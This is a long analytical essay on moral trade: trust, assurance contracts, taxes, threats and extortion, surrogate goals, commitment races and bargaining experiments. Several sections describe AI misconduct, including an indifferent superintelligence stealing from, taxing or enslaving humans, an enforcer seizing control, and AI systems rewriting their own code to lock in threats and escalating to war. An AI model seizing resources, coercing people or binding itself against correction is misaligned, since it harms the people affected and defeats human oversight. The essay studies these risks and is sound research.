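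An early deal could also forbid anyone to create locusts. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this kind of control, but it frightens him because the power to prevent competition could also be used to impose tyranny or stagnation. The break-even gain does not account for this risk. If keeping out the locusts meant handing control to one ruler, everyone else would face the original gamble again.

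The danger may also be smaller than it sounds. If the commenter is right that space favours defenders, selection would largely stop once every place had an owner, and the owners could then trade safely. In the Q&A after his talk, Carlsmith admitted that the locust example was slightly unfair because he had chosen the one goal that makes coordination impossible. Actual competition might never produce a goal like that.

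Traders might also survive while their values do not. An audience member suggested that competition in markets rewards people for giving others what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has the money. Two unconscious agents, one making staples and the other paperclips, might have a large gain multiplier from trading with each other, but a person who cares only about conscious beings might see nothing of value in what they made.

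## What enforcement trade needs

Victoria gains from her deal with Paul only if he gives up meat and would otherwise have kept eating it. Ord calls her confidence in the first condition factual trust and her confidence in the second counterfactual trust. He considers a lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Deals that many people pay for together also have to overcome free-riding.

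### Whether the other side keeps its word

Shoppers need some factual trust at the greengrocer's, but they can look at the apples before paying. Paul's side of the deal goes on for years, mostly out of Victoria's sight. Swapping votes is easier, because the parties only need to trust each other until both have voted.

Friends may just trust each other. Other people can ask for evidence, such as donation receipts, and end the deal if it doesn't arrive. Without such checks, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. Regular checks turn the deal into the kind of repeated dealing that gives Tomasik some hope, provided both sides expect enough future rounds.

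They could also each leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if they broke the deal. Ord compares this to contract law, which makes it costly for an actor to walk away from a film but doesn't force the actor to make it. The deposit has to be large if cheating is hard to detect. Suppose Paul would save $500 a year by cheating and had a 10% chance of being caught. It would take a deposit of at least $5,000 to deter him, or $50,000 if the chance were 1%.

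Consequentialists are awkward partners in moral trade, even though it seems to suit them well. Ord notes that if nobody can enforce a deal and no reputation is at stake, most forms of consequentialism imply that people should break it once the other side has done its part. Someone who thinks it is simply wrong to break a promise is easier to trade with.

The unbreakable contracts that Forethought expects from superintelligent AI would solve much of this. AI delegates could also search for deals people would never have noticed, using very few resources compared with the gains.

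### What the other side would have done anyway

Paul can use receipts to prove what he bought, but he can't prove what he would have bought without the deal. Ord thinks contract law can't solve this problem, and that long deals make it worse, because even Paul can't be sure how he would have eaten ten years later without the deal. He suggests deals of about a year between friends or people of known good character, who can believe each other's honest guesses.

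The same doubt affects ordinary charity. In *Counterfactual Trust*, Kaufman points out that when a charity claims to save a life for a certain sum, it implies that the life would have been lost without the gift. A donor cannot easily tell whether someone else would have given the money instead. Kaufman thinks good independent evaluators can mostly deal with this by tracking how much more money each charity can use.

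Doubt of this kind usually reduces the gain from a trade without eliminating it. If there is a 30% chance that Paul would have become a vegetarian this year anyway, the trade adds, in expectation, only 70% of a year's abstinence from meat, so Victoria should offer less for it.

Trades in resources need less counterfactual trust than trades in behaviour. A utilitarian who buys a claim to a distant galaxy gets control of it, so it hardly matters what the seller would have done there. If the seller had only promised to run a kinder society in that galaxy, the utilitarian would have to ask whether the seller would have done so anyway. The largest two-party gains in the models come from people who care little about distant space selling it to people who care a lot, so these gains are also among the easier ones to secure.

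### From two parties to a million

Two people can each make their side of a trade conditional on the other's. If Victoria stops giving, Paul goes back to eating meat, so she can't get his vegetarianism without giving. The million galaxy owners can't enforce a trade this way, because nobody can exclude a free-rider from the benefit. Some public goods are funded by at least partly excluding people who don't pay, but nobody can exclude people from a good they value simply because it exists.

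One solution is a contract that takes effect only if everybody signs. Every signature is then decisive, as it is between two people. But a single refusal, perhaps from someone who is confused or whose wishes the organiser misjudged, stops the deal. If each person signs with a probability of 99.9%, the contract has a 37% chance of taking effect among 1,000 people and about a 1 in 22,000 chance among 10,000.

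An assurance contract with a lower threshold is less fragile. People promise to pay if enough others promise too, and otherwise nobody pays. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on their private good. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1. The $900 spent on the shared good is worth $9 to each person, so signers gain $8 each and everyone else gains $9. Any payments beyond the 900th are wasted.

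Signing helps a person only if exactly 899 others sign, in which case it turns nothing into a gain of $8. If 900 or more others sign, it just costs $1. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone signs with the same probability, chosen so that these two effects balance:

8 × P(exactly 899 of the other 999 sign) = P(at least 900 of the other 999 sign)

The solution is a probability of about 89.5%. The chance that exactly 899 others sign is then 3.7%, the chance that at least 900 do is 29.8%, and 8 × 3.7% is indeed about 29.8%. The contract goes through about 33% of the time. (The formula that Forethought printed has 899 other people instead of 999, which must be a slip, since 899 people cannot supply 900 signatures. With 999 the calculation reproduces its results.)

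Each person can expect to gain about $2.70, compared with the $8 signers would gain if the deal were certain. Counting the dollar each would otherwise have spent privately, the gain multiplier is about 3.7 instead of 9. That multiplier would make up for a competitive loss of 73%, compared with 89% for a certain deal.

Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, since a lone signature achieves nothing. So is exactly 900 people signing, since each signature is then decisive, but the group would need some way to choose the 100 who benefit without signing.

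The same equation gives very different results for larger groups.

| People | Value of the shared good relative to a private one | Gain multiplier if everyone paid | Chance that a contract with a 90% threshold passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 33% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 81% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The row for 1 million people is the galaxy example, solved in the same way. In the last row, Forethought gives 0.001%, but solving its equation gives about 0.1%, so Forethought may have written the fraction 0.001 as a percentage. With either figure, the contract almost never passes, although it would give each person $900 of value for $1.

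The contracts in the second and last rows have the same thousandfold gain, yet one usually passes and the other almost never does. The number of signers typically strays from its average by an amount proportional to √N, so the chance that any one signature is decisive is proportional to 1/√N. The benefit of a decisive signature grows with N·m, where m is the relative value of the shared good. Whether people sign therefore depends on m√N, while the size of the gain depends on N·m. With a 90% threshold, the contract has an even chance of passing when m√N is about 0.42. If m is a thousandth, the contract needs about 175,000 people to reach that point, while a compulsory scheme benefits everyone once there are more than 1,000. If m is a millionth, the contract needs about 175 billion people and the compulsory scheme needs more than 1 million.

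Forethought concludes that such contracts usually fail at realistic population sizes unless the gains are enormous. This holds for weak concerns, but the galaxy owners would succeed four times out of five. All these figures assume that everyone signs with exactly the right probability, which real people would not do, so they describe the incentives better than they predict outcomes.

### Refund bonuses and matching funds

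The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed making signing more attractive through a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign (*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, 1998). Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example. Ten people each value a good at $100, and it costs $800, so each must pay $80. The tenth person gains nothing by refusing. By signing, they gain $20 if the other nine sign and the bonus if any of them refuses, so signing is better whatever the others do. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that such bonuses also work in laboratory experiments.

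But the example requires everyone to sign, so it is as fragile as any unanimous contract. With a 90% threshold, people refuse because they hope the others will fund the good without them, and a bonus paid only if the project fails does not change that hope. Forethought adds that the bonuses must be small compared with what people pay in, because otherwise the organiser could spend the bonus money on the good.

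The organiser also has to know what people would pay. If everyone values the good at somewhere between $1 and $2, the organiser can ask for 99.9 cents and collect nearly $1 from each of them. But suppose the values lie anywhere between $0 and $1, with every amount equally likely. Tabarrok thought the organiser's profit would still grow in proportion to the number of people. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* reworks the calculation and finds that it grows only with the square root, again because each person's chance of being decisive shrinks. By the post's formula, the profit before the cost of producing the good would be about $2 from 100 people who together value it at about $50, and about $200 from a million people who together value it at about $500,000. The post suggests that advanced AI might do better by predicting what each person would pay.

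Quadratic funding gives people another reason to contribute by matching their donations from a separate fund. In the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so 100 people giving $1 each would raise $10,000. The donors pay $100, and the fund must provide the other $9,900. Forethought doubts that anyone except a government that taxes people could supply that money.

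### Threatening to cancel

Suppose 899,999 galaxy owners sign a contract that needs 900,000 signatures. The contract lapses, but the signers could still gain almost 900-fold by going ahead without the rest. Everyone can foresee this, so a holdout has little reason to fear that the project will collapse. An assurance contract therefore needs a way to stop the signers from making a new deal after it lapses.

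Without enforcement, voluntary groups would be small. Suppose each owner decides whether to join, and those who join then do whatever is best for them as a group. Any group of more than 1,000 gains by switching to the shared good. With 1,001 members, each gets 1.001 instead of the 1 they would get alone. If one leaves, the remaining 1,000 have nothing to gain from switching, so the project ends and the leaver is no better off. An outsider has 2.001, with 1 from a private galaxy and 1.001 from the shared good, and would have only 1.002 after joining. The members therefore gain 0.1%, and everyone else's wealth roughly doubles in value, instead of the thousandfold gain that was possible.

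Saijo and Yamato (2009) showed in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* that this problem is very general. Earlier economists had designed schemes that fund the efficient amount of a public good, but assumed that everyone takes part. Saijo and Yamato let people choose whether to take part. In one of their examples, A has 3 units of wealth and B has 4. A's satisfaction is the wealth A keeps plus 2 ln G, and B's is the wealth B keeps plus 3 ln G, where G is the amount of the public good. If both take part in an efficient scheme, A pays 2, B pays 3, and A's satisfaction is 1 + 2 ln 5, or about 4.2. If A stays out, B alone pays 3, and A gets 3 + 2 ln 3, or about 5.2. If B stays out while A takes part, B gets about 6.1 instead of 5.8.

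They prove that no scheme meeting some mild conditions can guarantee that everyone wants to take part. One condition is that existing members' total payments do not rise when someone new joins. Under the standard efficient schemes, the cases in which everyone wants to take part become rarer as the group grows, and eventually vanish.

The theorems cover goods that people can produce in any amount, and they assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) point out that efficient participation can be an equilibrium when a good is all or nothing, like a bridge. Filling galaxies with happy people is a matter of degree, so this exception offers little help there. Forethought adds that the proof covers only some kinds of one-shot scheme. It has spent less time looking for schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already contributed, and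 thinks one might work.

Saijo and Yamato also say the usual schemes should work well if the organiser alone could produce the good and would produce none unless everyone took part. But the organiser would have to be powerful enough to stop everyone else from producing it. For the galaxy owners, that means an authority able to forbid 899,999 willing people from doing something that benefits them all.

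### Changing one's values to avoid paying

AI might make the unanimous contract workable. If an organiser could predict perfectly who would accept, it could offer the contract only to those people, and all of them would sign. Forethought sees a loophole. Someone who expects an offer could alter their own mind beforehand so that they no longer care about the shared good. The organiser would predict a refusal and leave them out, and they would spend their galaxy on themselves while the others funded the good. By their original values, this is the best result. But everyone has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody funds the good.

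The organiser could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared, and to cancel the deal if any of them refused. That would require reliable evidence of what people used to value. People could also change their values before the organiser made the promise, which would start a race to act first. Forethought suspects that this problem may have no solution.

The loophole may be less tempting than it looks. People who care about something for moral reasons often don't want to stop caring, and many would think it wrong to change their values to save money. Pretending not to care is much easier, but AI that could read people's values would prevent it. An organiser facing this loophole has a version of the counterfactual-trust problem, because it has to know what people would have wanted if they hadn't expected to be charged.

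### Taxes and contracts

A tax avoids all these problems because nobody can decline to pay. In the earlier example of 10 billion people, m√N is only 0.00002, so an assurance contract would practically never pass. A tax would secure the whole 1.9-fold gain.

The drawback, as Milton Friedman feared, is that a majority can tax an unwilling minority, whose own causes may go unfunded. A contract binds only those who agree to it, and any group with a common aim can make one. Forethought would prefer contracts if they worked, but for now it favours one government, or a few, that can tax people for goods they vote for. It warns against a future in which individuals completely control their own resources, or in which there are millions of independent states and nobody can make them contribute. It thinks social pressure works best in communities of hundreds or thousands of people, too few for most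 moral public goods.

Taxes and voluntary agreement can work together, because the power to tax changes what happens if people don't agree. Grüner and Koriyama (2012), in *Public goods, participation constraints, and democracy*, point out that earlier work assumed one person's veto would leave the public good unfunded. They assume instead that if people don't agree on a scheme, a majority vote decides whether to fund the good, with the cost shared equally. An efficient scheme that everyone accepts may then exist.

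Suppose three people would split the $90 cost of a project equally. Two of them value it at $35 each, and the third doesn't value it at all. If the first two pass it by majority vote, they gain $5 each and the third loses $30. All three would do better if the third paid the others $10 each to drop it. Without the threat of the vote, the third person would have no reason to pay. In the same way, someone who expects a tax for the shared good may agree to a contract they would otherwise have refused.

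### An enforcer that is itself a danger

A body that can tax a million galaxies, or stop people from funding things on their own, might also take the galaxies for itself. The more people gain from trade, the more of this risk is worth accepting. Suppose everyone else gets nothing if the enforcer seizes control. The 10 billion people whose value rises by a factor of 1.94 should refuse if they think the chance of a takeover is above about 48%. The galaxy owners, who gain a thousandfold, could rationally accept a 99% chance. People with satiable values who are already 95% satisfied can gain at most another 5% or so, and should refuse if the chance is above 5%. The parties who gain the most from a powerful enforcer will therefore be the least careful about creating it.

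Even a democratic enforcer can destroy gains from trade. Forethought points out that under majority rule, most people could ban something they don't especially value but a minority values highly. The bodhisattvas' 5,000-fold gain, for example, depended on buying distant galaxies from people who hardly cared about them. If the majority voted to leave those galaxies empty, the bodhisattvas would lose almost everything, while the majority would lose almost nothing by its own standards. Protecting the bodhisattvas would take rights that a majority could not easily remove, but those rights would limit the same body that has to be strong enough to tax.

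Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses economists' work on rulers and bandits to explain what might restrain an agent much stronger than everyone else. In the model, a superintelligent AI that doesn't care about human welfare wants zinc that humans own, which it can buy or steal. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, their threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc.

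If an AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, humans can move part of their production to another AI's territory. Stealing everything brings the AI a large gain now and little later, while "skimming" a part brings a moderate gain for as long as the humans stay. If stealing everything is worth 100 now and 10 in each later period, and skimming is worth 40 in every period, the AI skims as long as it values the next period at least two thirds as much as the present one. An AI without rivals faces the same calculation, because people who have lost everything produce less. It therefore taxes them, as a far-sighted autocrat would.

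In the most pessimistic version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, but humans can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced, so it pays in advance if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is impatient.

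This offers limited hope for moral trade. In the versions with rivals and with a monopolist, the AI never trades, because it always gains more by skimming or taxing. Thompson also accepts that a patient AI might keep humans as slaves, and would feed and educate them only as far as that raised their output. The argument depends on humans producing something the AI wants. Thompson argues that even an AI that was better than humans at everything could gain by leaving some work to them while it did something more valuable. But this shows only that human work would be worth something. It might still be worth less than the land and energy humans use, and then the threat of a strike would not deter an AI that wanted those resources.

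### Cooperation that needs no enforcer

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, is a proposal for cooperating with distant civilisations that never make contact. It relies on evidential decision theory, which holds that people should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, even if the act doesn't cause the outcome. Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of yourself in another room. Your choice can't affect your copy's, but your copy will almost certainly make the same choice. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends cooperating, because if you cooperate, you can expect your copy to cooperate too.

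Forethought applies this to a universe, or a multiverse, that may contain vast numbers of minds that reason somewhat as we do. If you spend a dollar on simulations of yourself, that is evidence that the others are simulating themselves, and their simulations are worth nothing to you unless those minds are exact copies of you. But if you spend it on something all of you value, that is evidence that they are doing the same, and you value what they create wherever it is. In effect, everyone who reasons as you do matches your dollar. The multiplier is roughly the number of correlated minds who share your view of the common good, divided by the number who share your private aims. Funding the shared good is the better choice if that ratio is greater than 1/m.

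This kind of trade needs no enforcement, because anyone who thinks "the others will pay, so I can keep my money" has to expect similar minds to think the same and keep theirs. Even a single ruler with nobody on Earth to trade with could expect the same matching from other civilisations, and Forethought suggests that it might be worth more than 10³⁰ dollars for every dollar the ruler gave.

That would weaken part of the case for sharing power, since a sole ruler could capture gains that otherwise require many owners. It would also give rivals less to fight about, because whoever won would fund something they all valued. Both points assume that whoever rules accepts the argument.

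Many philosophers would reject this argument. Causal decision theorists hold that you should consider only what your choice causes, and your dollar causes nothing in another universe. On that view, the ruler gives up a dollar's worth of self-simulations for a dollar's worth of a good the ruler values less. The argument also requires people to care about things they could never see or affect, and to care without limit. If someone's concern for the shared good levels off, and the universe already contains a great deal of it, a little more is worth almost nothing to them.

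The extent of the matching is uncertain even for people who accept evidential reasoning. Minds that reason like you may also tend to want what you want. If so, few minds would make the same decision as you while having different private aims, and the multiplier would be small. Members of Forethought disagree about how closely reasoning and aims go together. It is also unclear what the shared good would be. Forethought hopes that a wider range of minds would settle on something nearer to what is truly best, but thinks that civilisations capable of ECL might share only a preference for useful things such as survival, growth and knowledge.

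The strength of the correlation matters just as much. Suppose you have 1,000 exact copies, and a trillion other minds share only your view of the common good. You value a dollar for the shared good a thousandth as much as a dollar for yourself. If your choice is 1% correlated with the other minds' choices, a dollar spent on yourself counts for about 1,000 dollars, and a dollar given to the shared good counts for about 10 billion. The ratio is 10 million, so giving is much better. If the correlation is one in 10 million, the ratio is only about 100, and keeping the dollar is better. Nobody knows how to measure this correlation, and no one could ever check whether the other minds had given.

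## Threats and extortion

Unbreakable contracts would make threats as well as promises believable. Once the victim has refused, carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so people often back down, and their victims know it. Someone who could bind themselves in advance to follow through would be much more frightening.

### Telling an offer from a threat

Forethought imagines Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice could offer to run an animal sanctuary in return for some of Bob's resources. She could also threaten to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources for uses he considers worthless. Bob may do better by agreeing in both cases, so his agreement alone doesn't distinguish the trade from the threat. The test is whether he would prefer the result to a world in which Alice had never existed.

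| What Alice does | Value to Bob if he agrees | Value to Bob if he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to run a sanctuary | 60 | 50 |
| Threatens to mistreat animals | 40 | 20 |

Bob can turn down the offer, so it can't make him worse off than he would have been without Alice, but the threat makes him worse off whatever he chooses. If we measured his gain only from the disagreement point, giving in to the threat would look like the better deal, since it doubles his value from 20 to 40. A gain multiplier calculated this way would count extortion as a gain from trade.

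Victoria might think that fewer animals would have suffered if Paul had never existed, but he isn't threatening her, because he eats meat for convenience. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threatener as someone who proposes a harmful act that would otherwise not interest them. Paul would fit that description if he took up meat so that Victoria would pay him to stop. To tell the two cases apart, she has to know what he would have done without the prospect of payment, which is again the problem of counterfactual trust.

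### How a threat changes the bargain

Suppose Alice and Bob each have 50 units of resources, both have linear values, and they have nothing to trade, so each keeps 50. Alice then finds a way to spend 5 units on something that does 30 units of harm by Bob's values, and she commits to doing it unless he pays her.

If they fail to agree, Alice now has 45 units and Bob has 20, so this new disagreement point means a deal saves 35. If they split the saving equally, as in Nash bargaining, Alice ends up with 62.5 and Bob with 37.5. She has gained 12.5 units without producing anything. In this model, the victim loses half the difference between the harm the threat would do to the victim and the harm it would do to the threatener.

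The payment therefore rises with how much the victim cares. If Alice could do 100 units of harm using 2 units of resources, Bob would pay her 49 of his 50 units. No resources would be wasted, but Bob would lose 98% of his share, and trade would have to multiply the value of his remaining unit by 50 to make up for it.

If Bob were able and willing to make an equally damaging threat, the two threats would cancel out and each side would keep 50. But he may think it wrong to threaten anyone. Forethought suspects that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

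### When someone carries out a threat

If Bob and Alice understood each other perfectly, either he would pay or she would not threaten him. In practice, he may think she is bluffing when she has already committed herself to carrying out the threat. The result is an executed threat, meaning harm that someone inflicts after a victim refuses a demand. Unlike the locusts, Alice doesn't want the destruction, but she can no longer avoid it.

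A few executed threats could outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose a society spends 99 of its 100 units of resources on things worth 99. The remaining unit goes to carrying out threats, and the harm this does weighs 100 times as much as the good one unit produces. The total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

The competitive loss is then 101%, and the break-even formula stops working, because multiplying a negative total only makes it worse. To get back to 100, trade would have to raise the 99 units of good to 200 without increasing the harm. That is a factor of about 2.02, just above the limit of 2 for two equal parties with linear values. If executed threats used only 0.1% of resources, the total would be 89.9 and the loss would be about 10%.

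Forethought gives three reasons why harms might weigh so heavily. Some moral views give more importance to preventing bad things than to creating good ones. Others limit how good the world can be but not how bad. Some harms may also take fewer resources to produce than any good that would compensate for them. Nobody knows what share of resources would go to carrying out threats. Forethought says it has not looked closely into threats, and that little public writing exists because learning about the subject can itself make threats more likely.

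### Which values are most exposed

Forethought supposes that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of future resources, and asks whether trade could still lead to a future with most of the achievable value. The answer depends on which moral view is correct, and especially on whether that view sets an upper limit on how valuable a future can be.

How a view with a ceiling adds up goods and bads also matters. Suppose the ceiling is 100, and a future contains 1,000 units of good and 50 of bad. If the view subtracts the bads before applying the ceiling, the balance is 950, so the future scores 100. If it applies the ceiling to the goods alone and then subtracts the bads, the future scores 100 − 50 = 50. If there were ten times as much of both, the first method would still give 100, but the second would give 100 − 500 = −400. If the bads were also capped at 100, the second method would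 give zero.

| Correct moral view | If harms don't weigh much more than goods | If harms weigh much more |
|---|---|---|
| Has a ceiling, adds goods and bads together | A future with most of the achievable value is likely | Unlikely |
| Has a ceiling, counts goods and bads separately | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best or probably below zero | Unlikely, with a total probably below zero |
| Has no ceiling | Uncertain, and plausible mainly if the view is unusually resource-compatible with others | Unlikely |

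Satiable values, which limited resources can fully satisfy, are easy to accommodate when the only danger is waste, but threats can make them hard to accommodate. If a person with such values counts every harm separately, one threat carried out in a distant galaxy may outweigh everything they have, and a richer universe only gives threateners more resources.

Forethought thinks that if nobody could carry out threats that destroy value, trade would fall short only for linear views. It therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up a lot. In the example above, a society that used 20 of its 100 units to prevent them would have 80 left instead of −1.

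### Banning threats, or refusing to pay

Forethought isn't convinced that everyone would agree to a law against threats, or that such a law would last. The ability to threaten Bob is worth 12.5 units to Alice, so she would want about that much from him in return for giving it up. If each could hurt the other equally, a ban would weaken neither one's bargaining position and would remove the risk of disaster. Agreement is therefore easiest between parties of similar strength and ruthlessness. A court would also have to distinguish threats from offers, and anyone strong enough to punish every threatener could make threats of their own.

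Bob could instead commit to never giving in. Alice demands 12.5 units and would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, so threatening him is worthwhile if she thinks he is more than about 29% likely to give in. To deter her, he has to make her at least about 71% sure that he will refuse. If he fails, she may make the threat and carry it out when he refuses, and he would suffer the whole harm.

Tobias Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a policy of refusing to give in to threats makes threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to punish people for adopting it. They would aim the punishment at whatever those people cared about most.

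### Surrogate goals

Baumann proposes giving threateners a harmless target. Suppose Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also wants intensely to prevent any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. If Bob wants to extort money from her, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere rather than killing her.

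People can't easily change their goals like this, though Baumann wonders whether strong reactions to flag burning work similarly. The proposal is meant mainly for AI systems that act on someone's behalf. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a business owner whose rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business. The owner could instruct an AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. If the rival then threatened to burn the money instead, the rival's bargaining position would be the same, but carrying out the threat would not hurt the business.

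In the earlier example, if every executed threat hit a surrogate goal, society would lose only the 1 unit that threateners spent, and the break-even gain would be about 1.01. Victims would still give up as much as before, so surrogate goals address the harm from executed threats but don't reduce extortion.

Surrogate goals are also hard to design. Baumann wants a surrogate goal that almost never matters outside threats, and that nobody can threaten in the same act as the original goal. Threateners must believe that the victim really cares about it. They should also find it about as attractive to threaten as the original goal. If it is less attractive, they will return to the original goal, and if it is more attractive, they will make more threats. This balance can shift over time, for example if a new mining technique makes platinum spheres cheap. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate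 goals*, Baumann adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the different threats are.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an agent who now cared about spheres would have reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, and so on. Baumann thinks the agent could prevent this by committing not to change its goals again.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money, and tried several older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Instructing the models to treat the two alike worked poorly. A method with three prompts did much better. The model first checked whether a message contained a threat to burn money, then translated that threat into an ordinary one, and finally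 responded to the translation, with no mention of surrogate goals in the last prompt. Training a model on examples made its responses to the two kinds of threat match slightly more closely, but changed its behaviour more in situations without threats.

These results cover how victims respond to threats, but not how threateners behave. Even for victims, the models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real victim might also retaliate or call for help. The experiments had no threatener who could choose a target, so they don't show that anyone would threaten the harmless goal instead of the real one.

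### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that leaves nobody worse off, however the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they don't have to agree about who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. They give the second driver a third option, conceding, which is worth 8 to the first driver and 0 to the second. The second driver never concedes, because swerving is always better for them. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, which the drivers can share if they can make binding payments.

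The players agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" in secret and reveal their answers at the same time. The agreement sets out what they will actually do and who will pay whom.

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

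If the first driver dares and the second swerves, for example, the second actually concedes and receives 3 of the first driver's 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots, crashing with a probability of 5 in 12 and swerving otherwise. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, and no outcome is worse for either driver. The result when both dare is less bad, but the reward for daring has shrunk by the same proportion, so neither driver has a reason to be more reckless than before.

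The agreement needs binding commitments. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), used promises that others can check by watching the players' actions, such as a promise not to use a certain option.

Without the option to concede, every outcome except the crash is worth 6 in total, so payments between the drivers can't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the drivers sell an outsider a claim that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both did, they would choose an outcome worth 6 instead of crashing and pay the outsider the 24 that a crash would have destroyed. Each would end up at −9, as in a crash. An outsider who thinks each driver has a 1-in-6 chance of daring would pay up to two thirds of a unit for the claim, and the drivers would split that money whatever happened.

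A game often has several safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to choose. In simulations of random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one. DiGiovanni (2026) warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that AI systems or the people overseeing them might rule out such agreements by locking in incompatible commitments first.

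### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences would face similar pressure whenever they bargain. They do well by committing before others can influence them, so they commit before they have thought carefully.

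The earlier contest, in which A had a 60% chance of winning, shows how this could go wrong. A binds itself to accept no less than 0.65 of the prize. B, unaware of this, binds itself to accept no less than 0.40. If only one of them had made a commitment, the other would have given in rather than fight. But their demands add up to 1.05, more than the whole prize, so they fight and get 0.42 and 0.28 on average.

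Agents can end up in conflict even if they are not greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, and the other uses a different standard of fairness. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code, and might have less to fear from retaliation. Even so, he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an AI could avoid pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the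 proposal might stop a small overlap in demands from escalating into disaster.

Committing early to a surrogate goal is less dangerous than committing early to a demand, because it takes nothing from the other side. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before any policy of refusing to give in to threats, so that if threateners punish the policy, they target the surrogate goal and do no real harm.

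### Who still gains

Forethought's February 2026 essay on moral public goods considers threats against groups that fund such goods together, where one threat can target something all the members dislike. Forethought doubts that such threats would leave the members worse off on balance, by their own values, than if they had not coordinated, but it does not model this judgement.

People who care more about preventing bad outcomes than about creating good ones may lose from coordination. Suppose coordination raises the value of the future from 10 to 100 for each member, but brings a 1% chance of an executed threat that does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 1, so most members gain a net 89. Someone who weighs harm 100 times as heavily counts the expected harm as 100 and loses 10. Staying out of the deal would not protect them, because they care about the harm wherever it happens.

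## Experiments on bargaining, joint funding and values people will not trade

Most of the models assume that people who could all gain from a deal will make it unless something specific, such as secrecy, distrust or free-riding, gets in the way. Experimenters can test this because they set the payoffs, so they know how much each pair or group could have gained.

### Whether people find the efficient bargain

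The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome, the one with the largest total gain, whoever has the legal right to decide. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer tested this claim, known as the Coase theorem, in 1982. In one set-up, a coin toss made one of two people the controller, who could take $12 and leave the other with nothing. If the two agreed on a different option, they would have $14 to divide. Pairs usually chose the $14, as the theorem predicts, but often split it equally.

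The equal split does not fit the Nash solution, which predicts $13 for the controller and $1 for the other person because the deal adds only $2 to what the controller could get alone. Controllers who settled for $7 took $5 less than they could have got without a deal. Tomasik expects power to decide how parties divide the gains, but here it often didn't, perhaps because people felt that winning a coin toss gave them no claim to more.

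The players in this set-up knew each other's payoffs. In *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, Hoffman and Spitzer (1986) list perfect knowledge, costless bargaining and costless courts among the Coase theorem's conditions. In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Private Information*, McKelvey and Page (2001) compared pairs who knew each other's payoffs with pairs who didn't. The pairs with private information lost more of the possible gains, and many failed to agree. Their results also stayed closer to the disagreement point.

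Theory predicts some of this failure. In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and it is uncertain whose is higher, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the good more. Fearon identified the same problem of secrets as a cause of war.

### Paying for what might have happened anyway

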